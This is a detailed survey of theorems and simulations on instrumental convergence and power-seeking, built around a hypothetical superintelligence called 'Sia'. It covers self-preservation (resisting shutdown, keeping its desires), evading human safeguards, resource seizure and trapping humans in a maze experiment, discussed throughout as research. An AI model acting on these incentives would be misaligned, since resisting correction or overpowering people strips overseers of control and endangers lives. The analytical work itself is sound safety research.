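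Abundance could still matter in two ways. If Sia already had all the energy it could use, nothing from the Earth would raise its utility above u, and Theorem 2 wouldn't apply. The Bit Universe avoids this by starting with enough zeros elsewhere for Sia to work on. Abundance could also make the gain from one more planet so small that a slight concern for people might outweigh it. Theorem 3 allows for this, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares didn't estimate the size of the gain or the concern.

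They also mention the psychologist Steven Pinker and the biologist Mark Pagel, who argued in the same essay collection as Tipler that there is no reason to expect AI systems to work against human values and get around the safeguards people set. In the model, a safeguard works if it removes an action from those Sia can take. If Sia has the resources for a plan that gets around the safeguard and has higher utility, Sia chooses that plan. Pinker and Pagel could fairly reply that the model doesn't show such a plan would exist.

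### Which assumptions matter

A commenter on *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, an online summary, objected to its claim that Benson-Tilsen and Soares had proved instrumental convergence. The commenter argued that instrumental convergence isn't a mathematical claim, so nobody can prove it. In the commenter's view, we can only build toy models, then ask how much the results change when the model does and how relevant the model is to reality. The commenter still expected instrumental convergence to appear in a wide range of models.

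Two of the assumptions matter less than they seem to. The first is that utility is a sum over regions. Theorem 2 doesn't need this, because its proof uses only the fact that Sia's utility doesn't depend on h. Sia's preferences about the other regions can depend on one another. For example, Sia might want two of them to match, which no sum over regions can represent because the value of each region's state depends on the other's.

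The same is true of the assumption that only final states count. If Sia cares about universe histories but not about anything that happens in h, it will still take a useful cheap lunch there. But an agent that cares about histories is less likely to be indifferent to people. It might also object to the act of taking, which may leave no record in the final state.

The separation between regions matters more. In the model, one region can affect another only through Sia's resources, so factories in a neighboring region can't poison the air in h. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has no such boundaries. Side effects from other regions might therefore kill people even if Sia left their own region alone.

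The theorem assumes that extracting resources uses up less than it yields, but this is a claim about the physical world that the theorem can't support. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the result in November 2015, states this condition. People affect how much extraction uses up, but the model treats them as part of the environment, so their resistance has to be built into the rule for their region, where Sia can predict it perfectly. A rival of similar power would be harder to include. Sia is also outside the universe it acts on, so nobody can switch it off unless we add a special state in which it loses all its actions. And it always finds the best plan, which would require near-omniscience. Most of this is acceptable for an agent as powerful as Sia, but a weaker machine might not find a plan that gains more resources than it uses.

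Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls this the Regional Allocation Model and objects that it rests on a premise about trade-offs between values, not on instrumental convergence. As an example of such a trade-off, he says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. In terms of Theorem 3, his Δ is larger than his gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could accept that such values can outweigh a gain, since one of their two recommendations is to give powerful agents goals that include people. The other is to avoid building agents that maximize a utility function at all.

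### Features left out of an objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper they presented at a conference in 2020, got a similar result without dividing the world into regions. A person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot's objective mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. All the features draw on limited resources, which the paper represents by a constraint:

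C(s) ≤ 0

Here s lists the amount of each feature, and C rises whenever any feature increases. Each feature also has a minimum.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure.

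Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1 and the other two amounts at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises at first, and if all four amounts reach 5 it peaks at 20. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that every choice of two features for the objective eventually led to a loss.

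The first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every feature its objective leaves out is at its minimum. If one weren't, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature the objective includes, so the state would not have been final.

Whether this is a disaster depends on how far the omitted features can fall. If some omitted feature can fall far enough, the paper's second theorem gives the exact condition under which the loss can be as large as we like: for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The condition holds, for example, if each added unit of a feature contributes less utility than the last, relative to how much it counts against the constraint, and three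 further conditions are met. This relative value must fall towards zero, the features must contribute separately to utility and to the constraint, and each added unit must count against the constraint by at least some fixed positive amount.

If Sia's goal leaves out human welfare, the first theorem implies that welfare ends up at its minimum, which for an agent like Sia presumably includes extinction. The theorem covers only goals that always favour more of whatever they mention, and many random utility functions would not. It also requires human welfare to compete with everything else for resources. If healthy people supplied something Sia needed, more welfare could leave more resources for its other purposes, and the theorem would not apply.

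Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the robot can do good if it keeps the omitted features fixed, or if people revise its objective often enough and it doesn't waste resources. Both remedies require someone to still control the robot, so they wouldn't help people whom Sia had already overpowered.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that it is unclear whether disasters of this kind are easy to avoid. They compare a robot that behaves at random with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal, such as maximizing the output of an untrained neural network. The randomly behaving robot falls over and lies there, while the superintelligent one might rearrange the world into something people wouldn't recognize.

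They then ask how much information about human preferences a goal must contain to be safe. Let V be the lowest acceptable value of the result, and let r be roughly the value that comes from maximizing the best random goal. Let p be the highest chance that any particular outcome is attainable, for an agent that knows how the world works. The information needed, in bits, is at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/r) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − r))]

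If V is 0.5 and r is 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.3. If p is also one in a million, the goal must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what people want, and a random goal contains none.

The theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is tells the agent nothing about any other, which is clearly false of human preferences. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value, and they argue that the number would usually still be very large. But they assume that r is close to zero, so their calculation isn't evidence that a random goal would be bad for people.

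## Theorems about random reward functions, 2018 to 2022

Omohundro claimed that more resources help with "most" goals, and Goertzel asked whether "most" meant 90% or 0.01%. The theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't settle this because they don't use a distribution over goals. Alexander Matt Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, defined "most" and proved theorems about it with Smith and other colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They argued that the tendency to seek power comes from the layout of the agent's environment and doesn't require any instincts. Some critics had said that people who fear power-seeking machines are imagining human instincts in them.

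### States, actions and rewards

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, which model an agent acting step by step. At each step, the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent chooses an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

A reward function R gives each state a number. If the world passes through the states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, the agent's utility is

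U = R(s_0) + γ R(s_1) + γ² R(s_2) + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's patience. If γ is 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for a hundredth of its value. If γ is close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, and in the limit the agent cares only about its average reward over the long run. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

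A reward function therefore produces a restricted kind of utility function. It can favour worlds that contain many paperclips, but it can favour worlds in which Sia kept a promise only if the state includes some record of the promise and of what Sia did about it.

### Three quarters of random goals favour staying on

Suppose Sia's designers are about to switch it off. If Sia lets them, the world settles permanently into state D. If Sia stops them, it can steer the world into state A, B or C and keep it there. Sia cares only about its long-run average reward, which depends only on the state where the world ends up.

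Now draw a reward for each of the four end states, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four are open to Sia only if it stays on. So

P(staying on is best) = 3/4

If the agent could still reach k end states by staying on, the probability would be k/(k + 1), or 99% when k is 99. This applies the formula M/N for symmetric distributions to a choice between two actions.

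Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on independent draws, so they defined "most reward functions" by relabelling the states. For example, the rewards 10, 5, 3 and 0 can be assigned to four states, A, B, C and D, in 24 ways. D gets the highest reward in six of them, and another state gets it in the other 18. These counts are the same for any four different rewards. Turner and colleagues call an action optimal for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many relabelled versions favour the action as favour the alternative.

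The argument behind the theorems is short in this example:

1. Take any reward function under which it is best for Sia to let the designers switch it off. D has the highest reward.
2. Swap the rewards of D and A. A now has the highest reward, so it is best for Sia to stay on.
3. Two different reward functions never become the same one after this swap. So at least as many versions favour staying on as favour switching off.

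The general theorem applies when swapping pairs of states can turn the set of end states that one action leaves open into part of the set that another action leaves open. An end state can also be a loop that the agent repeats forever. For an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, we only need to compare the end states it can reach. For a less patient agent, the paths must match as well, and Turner and colleagues admit that few environments are so symmetrical.

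One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost is just to Pac-Man's left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. Under most reward functions, it is therefore best to avoid the ghost, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's usual score.

The theorem implies only that Sia would usually avoid switching off now. Sia might still switch itself off later, once it had arranged the world to its liking. Like M/N, the count depends on how we list the states. It would fall to 1/2 if we described A, B and C as a single state, "Sia is on". The count also gives every relabelled version equal weight, however likely anyone is to build a machine with that goal. Designers who want a machine that accepts being switched off will try to give D the highest reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge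 that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't favour harmful kinds of power-seeking.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense, and being tied up takes it away. To measure the power an agent has in a state s, they average over reward functions how well it could do from there:

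POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R(s, γ) is the highest utility that an agent with reward function R can expect if it starts in s, and E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose we draw each reward uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Once Sia is off, it gets the reward of D for ever, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. If it stays on and can move directly to A, B or C, it gets the highest of three rewards. The highest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), so its POWER is 3/4. (This average reward equals the earlier probability of 3/4 only by coincidence.) Staying on gives Sia more POWER and is also optimal for most reward functions.

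The action that gives an agent the most power isn't always the one most likely to be optimal for a random goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, describes an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions and the second for two thirds. This can happen because POWER is an average, and an action can have a higher average while being worse for most goals. Suppose one action would achieve 10, 4 and 4 on three equally likely goals, and another would achieve 5 on each. The first has the higher average, 6 against 5, but the second is better for two of the three goals. Turner and colleagues show that an agent with a random goal does tend to take the action that gives it the most power when it is choosing between two separate sets of end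 states, one of which contains a copy of the other.

An agent that keeps its options open also has a reason not to destroy things. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. A broken vase can't be restored, so most reward functions favour leaving it alone at first. Killing everyone on Earth would be at least as hard to undo, and Sia might put it off for the same reason. But this protects people only until Sia moves towards the end state it likes best, and M/N still limits how often people do well in that state. It also assumes that people, like the vase, aren't closing off Sia's options, for example by trying to switch it off.

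### From perfect agents to trained ones

The theorems of 2019 concern agents that follow optimal policies, which no real machine does in a complicated world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops that requirement. It covers any procedure that makes a choice based on a setting, such as a reward function. Such a procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if relabelling the setting can redirect its choice from the first set to the second.

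In their simplest example, Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, an agent that maximizes utility chooses death. Swapping the 10 with either of the other numbers makes it choose a fruit. Their main theorem generalizes this. If each setting that leads to death has n relabelled versions that lead to survival, and no two settings share a version, then the settings that lead to survival outnumber the others by at least n to 1. The ratio is 2 to 1 in the Pac-Man example and 3 to 1 in the example with Sia's four end states. The earlier definition of "most" guaranteed only that the survival settings were at least as numerous as the others.

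An agent can be retargetable without having a goal. One example is an agent that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. An agent that always chooses death, whatever its setting, is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli then apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. If a reward function gives a random value to the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps, most reward functions favour leaving the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it. But a trained agent can act on such a reward only if its training explores well enough. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can train it to leave. A better algorithm might find a key in the first room and a sword in a later one. Its agent then stays in the first room if the key is worth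 more, but leaves if we swap the two values.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) suspect that better training methods are generally easier to retarget, since a method is useful partly because people can point it at many different tasks. They speculate that, if so, advanced training would produce agents that seek power under most reward functions. They also list cases in which their results would give no cause for concern, such as when the agent shares human interests or its choices aren't retargetable.

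Turner became more cautious about how people used this work. A footnote in the 2022 paper warns that a trained agent may not want reward at all. Rewards adjust the agent's network during training, but the agent may pursue something else in new situations. In an online discussion, another researcher had told Turner that thinking about optimal policies was a mistake, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would take infinite computing power. Turner disagreed at the time, but later added that the other researcher had been right and that ignoring the point was a serious error that had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems revealed something about agents that plan with their own utility function.

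Sia is an agent of that kind by assumption, so these cautions weaken claims about Sia less than claims about machines that companies train with rewards. Thorstad has also criticized the theorems, from a philosopher's point of view.

### Goals about whole histories

Turner and Tadepalli also show that the answer depends on what the random goal is about. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose only climbing down the ladder avoids death. An agent with a random reward for where it ends up will usually climb down, but an agent with a random reward for the move itself will choose one of the four fatal moves 80% of the time.

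Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the 2019 paper with Turner, raised a more general version of this problem in 2018. He was answering the argument that a superintelligence must pursue goals because anyone could exploit an agent that didn't maximize expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, an online reply to him, summarizes his reasoning. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximizing a utility function doesn't show that an agent has a goal in the ordinary sense.

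*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a 2021 AI Impacts essay by Katja Grace, illustrates Shah's point with a creature that just twitches. We can assign a utility of 1 to the universe history in which the creature makes exactly the twitches it does, and 0 to every other history. The creature then maximizes its utility function perfectly by twitching, and taking over the Earth would only interrupt the twitching.

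*Against Instrumental Convergence*, another online post, similarly argues that a utility function fitted to an arbitrary agent only describes how the agent makes decisions. Its author expects that a random search for a mind able to run a paperclip factory would find one that ran the factory just well enough to pass our test. The mind might then shut down or daydream. When a commenter asked which distribution this assumed, the author suggested drawing programs at random, with shorter ones more likely, and keeping those that passed the test. The author did not calculate how many of these would seek power.

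A small decision tree shows why Shah's point matters for the theorems. Suppose that Sia first chooses whether to stay on or let its designers switch it off, and then gives one of three commands (left, ahead or right). If it is on, the commands lead to A, B and C respectively. If it is off, they do nothing, and the world stays in D. Sia can still give commands when it is off because a Markov decision process allows actions in every state, though they have no effect in a terminal state. We could also imagine that the designers lock Sia in a steel box, where it can move but can't change the outcome.

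| First choice | Command | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on | Left | A |
| Stay on | Ahead | B |
| Stay on | Right | C |
| Switch off | Left | D |
| Switch off | Ahead | D |
| Switch off | Right | D |

If we draw a random reward for each end state, staying on is best with probability 3/4, as before. Now draw an independent random utility for each complete history of actions and observations. The world in this example is predictable, so each sequence of actions produces only one sequence of observations, and there are six histories, one for each row. Each is equally likely to be the best, and Sia is on in three of them:

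P(staying on is best) = 3/6 = 1/2

The bias towards staying on is gone, and adding more steps doesn't bring it back. With ten commands instead of one, there are 3^10 = 59,049 histories in which Sia stays on and the same number in which it doesn't.

Under this distribution, every sequence of commands is equally likely to be the one Sia ranks highest, so Sia would seem to an observer to be choosing commands at random. It might fall over, like Marklund and colleagues' randomly behaving robot. People would probably be safe unless many single commands were dangerous in themselves, but not because Sia valued human welfare.

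The usual reply is that hardly any of these utility functions are what anyone means by a goal. Most have no description much shorter than a full list of utilities, so Arbital's feasibility objection applies and a simplicity prior would make them extremely improbable. People's goals aren't like this either. A woman who wants to be in Paris by evening doesn't have a separate preference for each way she might drum her fingers on the train.

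The reply is right about most utility functions over histories, but simplicity alone doesn't restore the bias, since "always choose left" and "keep twitching" are both very short goals. To get back to 3/4 in the example, we have to assume that Sia doesn't care which commands it gives while it is off, so that the last three rows of the table count as one outcome. The reply thus adds the assumption that goals are mostly about how the world turns out rather than what the agent does along the way.

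That may be a good assumption about machines that people build, because people usually want results. But it is an assumption about the process that produces an agent's goals, and we have supposed that nobody knows what process produced Sia's. According to the online reply to Shah, his argument is technically sound but overlooks a connection between consistent choices and goals. Grace's essay defends the claim that the arguments about exploitation imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, which is weaker than the claim Shah attacked. Turner agreed that random utility functions over universe histories might not make agents seek power. He thought the functions that do might have most of the probability under a simplicity prior, but he didn't prove it.

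People who are hopeful about Sia need a similar assumption. Their argument from complex systems works best if Sia's goals are about whole histories. But if the value Sia places on each history were drawn independently, Sia would have no consistent attitude to people's lives. So they have to assume that Sia's goals are about whole histories and also follow some pattern.

### Does one agent's power come at another's expense?

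Even if Sia would seek power, it doesn't follow that people would be worse off. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents tend to gather resources to the detriment of others around them, but said they didn't yet understand formally if, when or why an agent that seeks power takes it from others.

Harris and Suo (2022) studied this question in a simulation in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*. They did the work at Gladstone AI, which Edouard Harris co-founded. They put two agents, a "human" and an "AI", in a maze on a seven-by-seven grid with 31 open cells, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 possible pairs of positions. Each agent's reward depends on both positions. Harris and Suo drew the two agents' rewards uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently of each other, so the correlation between their goals was zero.

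The experiment had three steps:

1. The human learned an optimal policy for each of its reward functions, while the AI moved at random.
2. Harris and Suo froze the human's policies, and the AI learned the best response to each of them for each of its own reward functions.
3. They calculated each agent's POWER at every pair of positions, averaged over the reward functions. The human's POWER measured how well its old policies worked now that the trained AI was in the maze.

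They then compared the two agents' POWER across all pairs of positions. A correlation of 1 would mean that positions good for one agent were equally good for the other, and a correlation of −1 would mean that one agent's gain always came with the other's loss. They ran the comparison for short-sighted (γ = 0.1) and far-sighted (γ = 0.99) agents, with and without a rule that the two agents could not occupy the same cell. The rule reduced the number of pairs to 930.

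| Correlation between the agents' POWER | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the agents' goals were unrelated. Even when the agents could pass through one another, the human did worse if the AI had more options. In one position, the short-sighted human had a POWER of 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction. This is probably because the human's reward depended on where the AI was, and an AI at a junction could more easily reach the positions it preferred. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human stood, so in this version the AI had little to gain from weakening the human.

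That changed for far-sighted agents that couldn't share a cell. The AI had its highest POWER in positions from which it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had much less POWER there. This pattern began to appear fairly suddenly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9. For short-sighted agents, the rule against sharing a cell had the opposite effect, because both did badly when they stood next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart.

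In an earlier experiment on a three-by-three grid, Harris and Suo varied how similar the human's and the AI's goals were. The correlation between the two agents' POWER was 1 when they always had the same goal and about −0.5 when their goals were independent. It was zero when the AI had the human's goal about one time in five and an independent goal the rest of the time. On that grid, the AI's goals had to be somewhat favourable to the human to cancel out the conflict over power. The figure of one in five depends on the grid and on this way of mixing the goals, so it isn't an estimate for Sia.

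These experiments are some evidence that agents with unrelated goals can come into conflict. They favour the AI by design, because the human never adapts to it, much as people might never catch up with Sia. But nobody in the maze can trade, make an agreement or die. The AI's reward can also change whenever the human moves, though it gives no weight to whether the human gets what it wants. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, wouldn't care where the human stood.

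POWER measures what the AI could achieve from a position, averaged over many goals. In a particular run, the AI blocks the corridor only if its own reward function makes that worthwhile, so a negative correlation does not mean that the AI usually traps the human.

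## Philosophers test random desires, 2023 to 2025

The theorems about reward functions cover agents that collect a reward at each step. Gallow wanted results that held for any decision Sia might face, so he used ordinary expected utility theory and drew Sia's desires at random. He posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, in 2023 as part of a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, and published the final paper in 2024. He found that random desires make Sia more likely to make certain kinds of choice, but he thought this at most weakly supported the idea that a superintelligence would destroy humanity by default.

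### Drawing desires at random

Gallow starts with a finite list of worlds, each of which is a complete way that history could go. Sia's desires are a utility function that gives each world W a number. Gallow calls the desires random if our probabilities for these numbers meet three conditions:

- *Equal means:* we expect every world to satisfy Sia's desires to the same degree, μ.
- *Balance:* for each world, a number above μ by some amount is exactly as likely as a number below μ by that amount.
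- *Independence:* learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes others.

Drawing each world's value separately from the same bell curve meets all three. Gallow also assumes that the probabilities are continuous, so the chance of an exact tie is zero.

Gallow describes the worlds in enough detail to record what Sia did, and calls a decision described this way a "grand world" decision. Suppose Sia wants digits of pi and could take a break from calculating to turn people into computers. He argues that we shouldn't assume it cares only about the final number of digits, because it might dislike the interruption. So if Sia could get a trillion digits either by killing everyone or by leaving everyone alone, each of those worlds has its own number. By independence, we can't learn anything about one number from the other. Much of the later disagreement comes from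 this assumption.

Gallow's Proposition 3 states that if Sia's desires are random in this sense, it is as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A. This is true whatever the two acts do and however uncertain Sia is about their results. Gallow's proof uses a tool from probability theory called characteristic functions, but there is a shorter route:

1. Subtract μ from every number. This changes none of Sia's preferences, and each number is now as likely to be x as −x.
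2. Reverse the sign of every number. By balance and independence, the reversed desires are exactly as likely as the original ones.
3. The reversal turns EU(A) − EU(B) into its negative. So for all the desires that favour A, there are equally likely desires that favour B.

If Sia's only options were to kill everyone or leave everyone alone, it would therefore choose each with probability 1/2. For the same reason, the weight on human welfare had an even chance of being positive under the bell curve. Gallow doesn't offer 1/2 as an estimate of the real risk of extinction, since a real superintelligence would have far more than two options.

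### Three or more options

With more than two acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. If an act is certain to lead to one world, its expected utility is that world's number. If it could lead to many worlds, its expected utility is an average of many independent numbers, which tends to stay close to μ. An act with a predictable result is therefore more likely to have an extreme expected utility, which makes it more likely to be the best option and more likely to be the worst.

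If the numbers come from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of EU(A) is

σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The square root is 1 for an act certain to lead to one world, and 1/2 for an act that could lead to any of four equally likely worlds. Proposition 4 is that A is more likely to be the best act when its square root is larger, as long as the other acts stay the same. In Gallow's illustration, three acts leave different amounts to chance, and Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. If one act had a certain result and the other two could each lead to four equally likely worlds, the probabilities would be about 40%, 30% and 30%.

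Proposition 5 gives a lower bound. If Sia has n acts to choose from, the probability that it chooses any particular one is at least

1/2^(n−1)

Act A has at least a 25% chance of being the best of three acts, and at least a 12.5% chance of being the best of four. It has an even chance of beating any one alternative, and learning that it has beaten one doesn't lower its chance of beating the next. Its chance of being best is also at most 50%, because it must beat every alternative and it beats each of them only half the time. With three acts, each therefore has between a 25% and a 50% chance of being best.

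If killing everyone were one of three acts open to Sia, the chance of extinction would be at least one in four. But this lower bound falls quickly as the number of acts grows, to one in 524,288 with 20 acts. The result is therefore more or less worrying depending on how finely we divide Sia's options into separate acts, much as the chance of preservation depends on how we list the outcomes.

### Choices that lead to more choices

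Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make a series of choices. A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even if abandoning the plan would later be better for the agent. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want to do later and plans around that prediction.

Gallow illustrates the difference with a game in which Sia can choose to give up one paperclip. A perfect predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if it was going to give up the one. Before choosing, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Suppose Sia chooses whatever it would be most glad to learn that it had chosen. If it is resolute, it keeps the 90 paperclips, gives up the one, and ends up with 99. If it is sophisticated, it knows that it would refuse to give up the one after learning the prediction, and that the predictor would have foreseen this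 and given it nothing. So it gives up 90 to avoid learning the prediction, then gives up the one, and ends up with nine.

In simpler decisions, both kinds of agent favour choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If its desires for them come from the same bell curve, the first is its favourite with probability 1/10, so it waits with probability 9/10. A resolute Sia is likely to wait because nine of the ten plans begin with waiting, and a sophisticated Sia because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. Turner and colleagues used the same kind of count to show that most reward functions favour staying switched on.

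Gallow found a similar bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose prize a or prize b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. It can reach three worlds: it keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If the numbers Sia assigns to these worlds come from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to have the highest number, so Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Gallow expects the same bias in many other decisions, but not all.

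Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take the means to its goal, because the goal is no longer its own. For example, if a paperclip maximizer decides on Monday to want staples instead, it isn't irrational to make no paperclips on Tuesday. This may be right about Tuesday, but when the agent makes the decision on Monday, it still wants paperclips. If it always maximizes expected utility, it won't make a change that would mean fewer of them. The argument is therefore a better objection to the claim that every rational agent must preserve its goals than to Gallow's prediction about Sia, which is an expected utility maximizer by definition.

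### From these biases to human extinction

Gallow doubts that any of the three biases makes extinction the default. The bias towards leaving less to chance concerns how predictable the whole of history is, given Sia's plan. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to kill everyone might depend on how people fight back, which could be hard to foresee. The same bias could also count against acquiring new technology or greater intelligence, since Sia might not know what it would do with them.

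The bias towards more choices doesn't clearly favour extinction either. People could end Sia's choices by shutting it down, but other agents also create decisions that Sia would not otherwise face. The bias also doesn't always favour Sia's own survival. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, for up to nine rounds. This gives Sia ten possible plans, only one of which takes the safe option immediately. A resolute Sia that is equally likely to choose any plan will therefore play at least once with probability 9/10.

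This shows that a bias towards having later choices differs from a bias towards survival. But the example is unusual because the safe option ends the game. In most situations an agent that stays alive has more choices left than one that dies, so the bias would usually favour survival.

People might threaten Sia's ability to keep its desires, but they might also help Sia satisfy them. Gallow says we can't tell which matters more without knowing what Sia wants and what decision it faces, and he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions it might face.

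He also questions the common assumption that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so saying that Sia's costs would be low assumes something about its desires. This is a fair objection to the atoms argument's premise that what people live on is worth more to Sia than it would cost to take, because greater ability reduces the time and energy a project takes but doesn't stop an agent from disliking it.

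Gallow repeatedly warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do either. This is correct about any one plan, but there may be a great many ways to exterminate humanity, and their probabilities add up.

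### Equally likely plans and a very likely first step

A commenter on the draft used the same distinction between single plans and groups of plans to object to Gallow's conclusion. The commenter argued that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue a goal later, and that Gallow's models left out steps such as improving technology or gathering resources.

The commenter proposed a model that included them. In this model, the world consists of 1,000 numbers, and Sia acts on it for a million steps. A random utility function ranks trajectories, which are complete records of how the numbers change. Sia can make small edits to the numbers, or improve its intelligence, technology or resources to gain more control over them later. The commenter thought the vast majority of random utility functions would favour making these improvements early.

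In this model, if an early step opened up more choices, more plans would begin with it, which would make Sia more likely to take it. But those plans might also be less predictable, which would make each less likely to be the best. Gallow didn't know which effect would be larger. He was confident only that a resolute Sia would be equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

The commenter replied that this doesn't answer the question. Sia may be equally likely to prefer a plan of a million small edits or a plan that improves technology once and then makes 999,999 larger edits, even if almost every plan that could come out best begins by improving technology. The commenter made the model fully predictable and kept the number of available actions the same after technology improved, to remove both of Gallow's biases. A small edit changed a number by 0.01, and a larger edit changed it by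 0.1.

A much smaller model shows what is right about this reply. Suppose Sia has four steps in which to move a dial that starts at 0. It can move the dial up or down by 1 at each step. Or it can spend the first step improving its technology and then move the dial up or down by 10 at each of the other three. Its utility is

U = w × (final position of the dial)

where w comes from a bell curve centred on zero. Without the technology, the dial can get no further than 4 in either direction. With it, the dial can reach 30 or −30. Whether w is positive or negative, Sia's best plan begins by improving its technology.

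A plan of four small moves up has a utility of 4w, and a plan of the technology followed by three large moves up has a utility of 30w. Sia prefers the technology plan when w is positive and the other plan when w is negative, so each is better half the time. The commenter is therefore right that Proposition 3 doesn't rule out convergence on a first step, even when the convergence is certain.

Gallow's distribution would instead give each history in the example its own independent number from the bell curve. There are 2^4 = 16 histories in which Sia makes four small moves, but only 2^3 = 8 in which it improves its technology first, because the improvement uses up a step. Each of the 24 is equally likely to be the best, so Sia improves its technology with probability 8/24, or 1/3. The commenter acknowledged that the result depended "a little" on the distribution over desires, but in this example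 it depends entirely on that distribution.

Gallow was therefore right to be cautious about his distribution, and the commenter was right about what his theorem implies. Other commenters questioned whether the distribution is sensible. They objected to its assumption of independence because they expected an agent to value similar worlds similarly. For example, an agent that likes having a trillion paperclips will presumably also like having a trillion and one.

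This is a good objection if Sia has anything we would recognize as a goal. But anyone who assumes this must also specify which worlds count as similar. If Sia cares about the final position of the dial, two worlds are similar when the dial ends up in nearly the same place, and technology is useful. If Sia cares only about its own movements, two worlds are similar when Sia moved in nearly the same way, and technology may be useless.

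Dropping the assumption that utilities are independent also affects whether Sia values people. If similar worlds have similar utilities, Sia can consistently like or dislike human welfare, which it can't do when utilities are independent. But it is also more likely to have a consistent use for resources. So someone who argues that random goals are coherent enough to include people should usually expect those goals to give Sia reasons to gain control too.

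### Dreamland

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, a working paper from November 2024, Thorstad asked how much the earlier theorems contribute to the argument that AI threatens human existence. He thinks the argument needs a premise he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue certain things so far that their success would permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Thorstad pursues money to some extent, since he hopes to receive a salary every month, but very few people who want money are trying to rule the world.

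He argues that Turner and colleagues show something much weaker, since their claim about gathering resources was only a conjecture. An agent might resist being switched off without wanting to control anyone.

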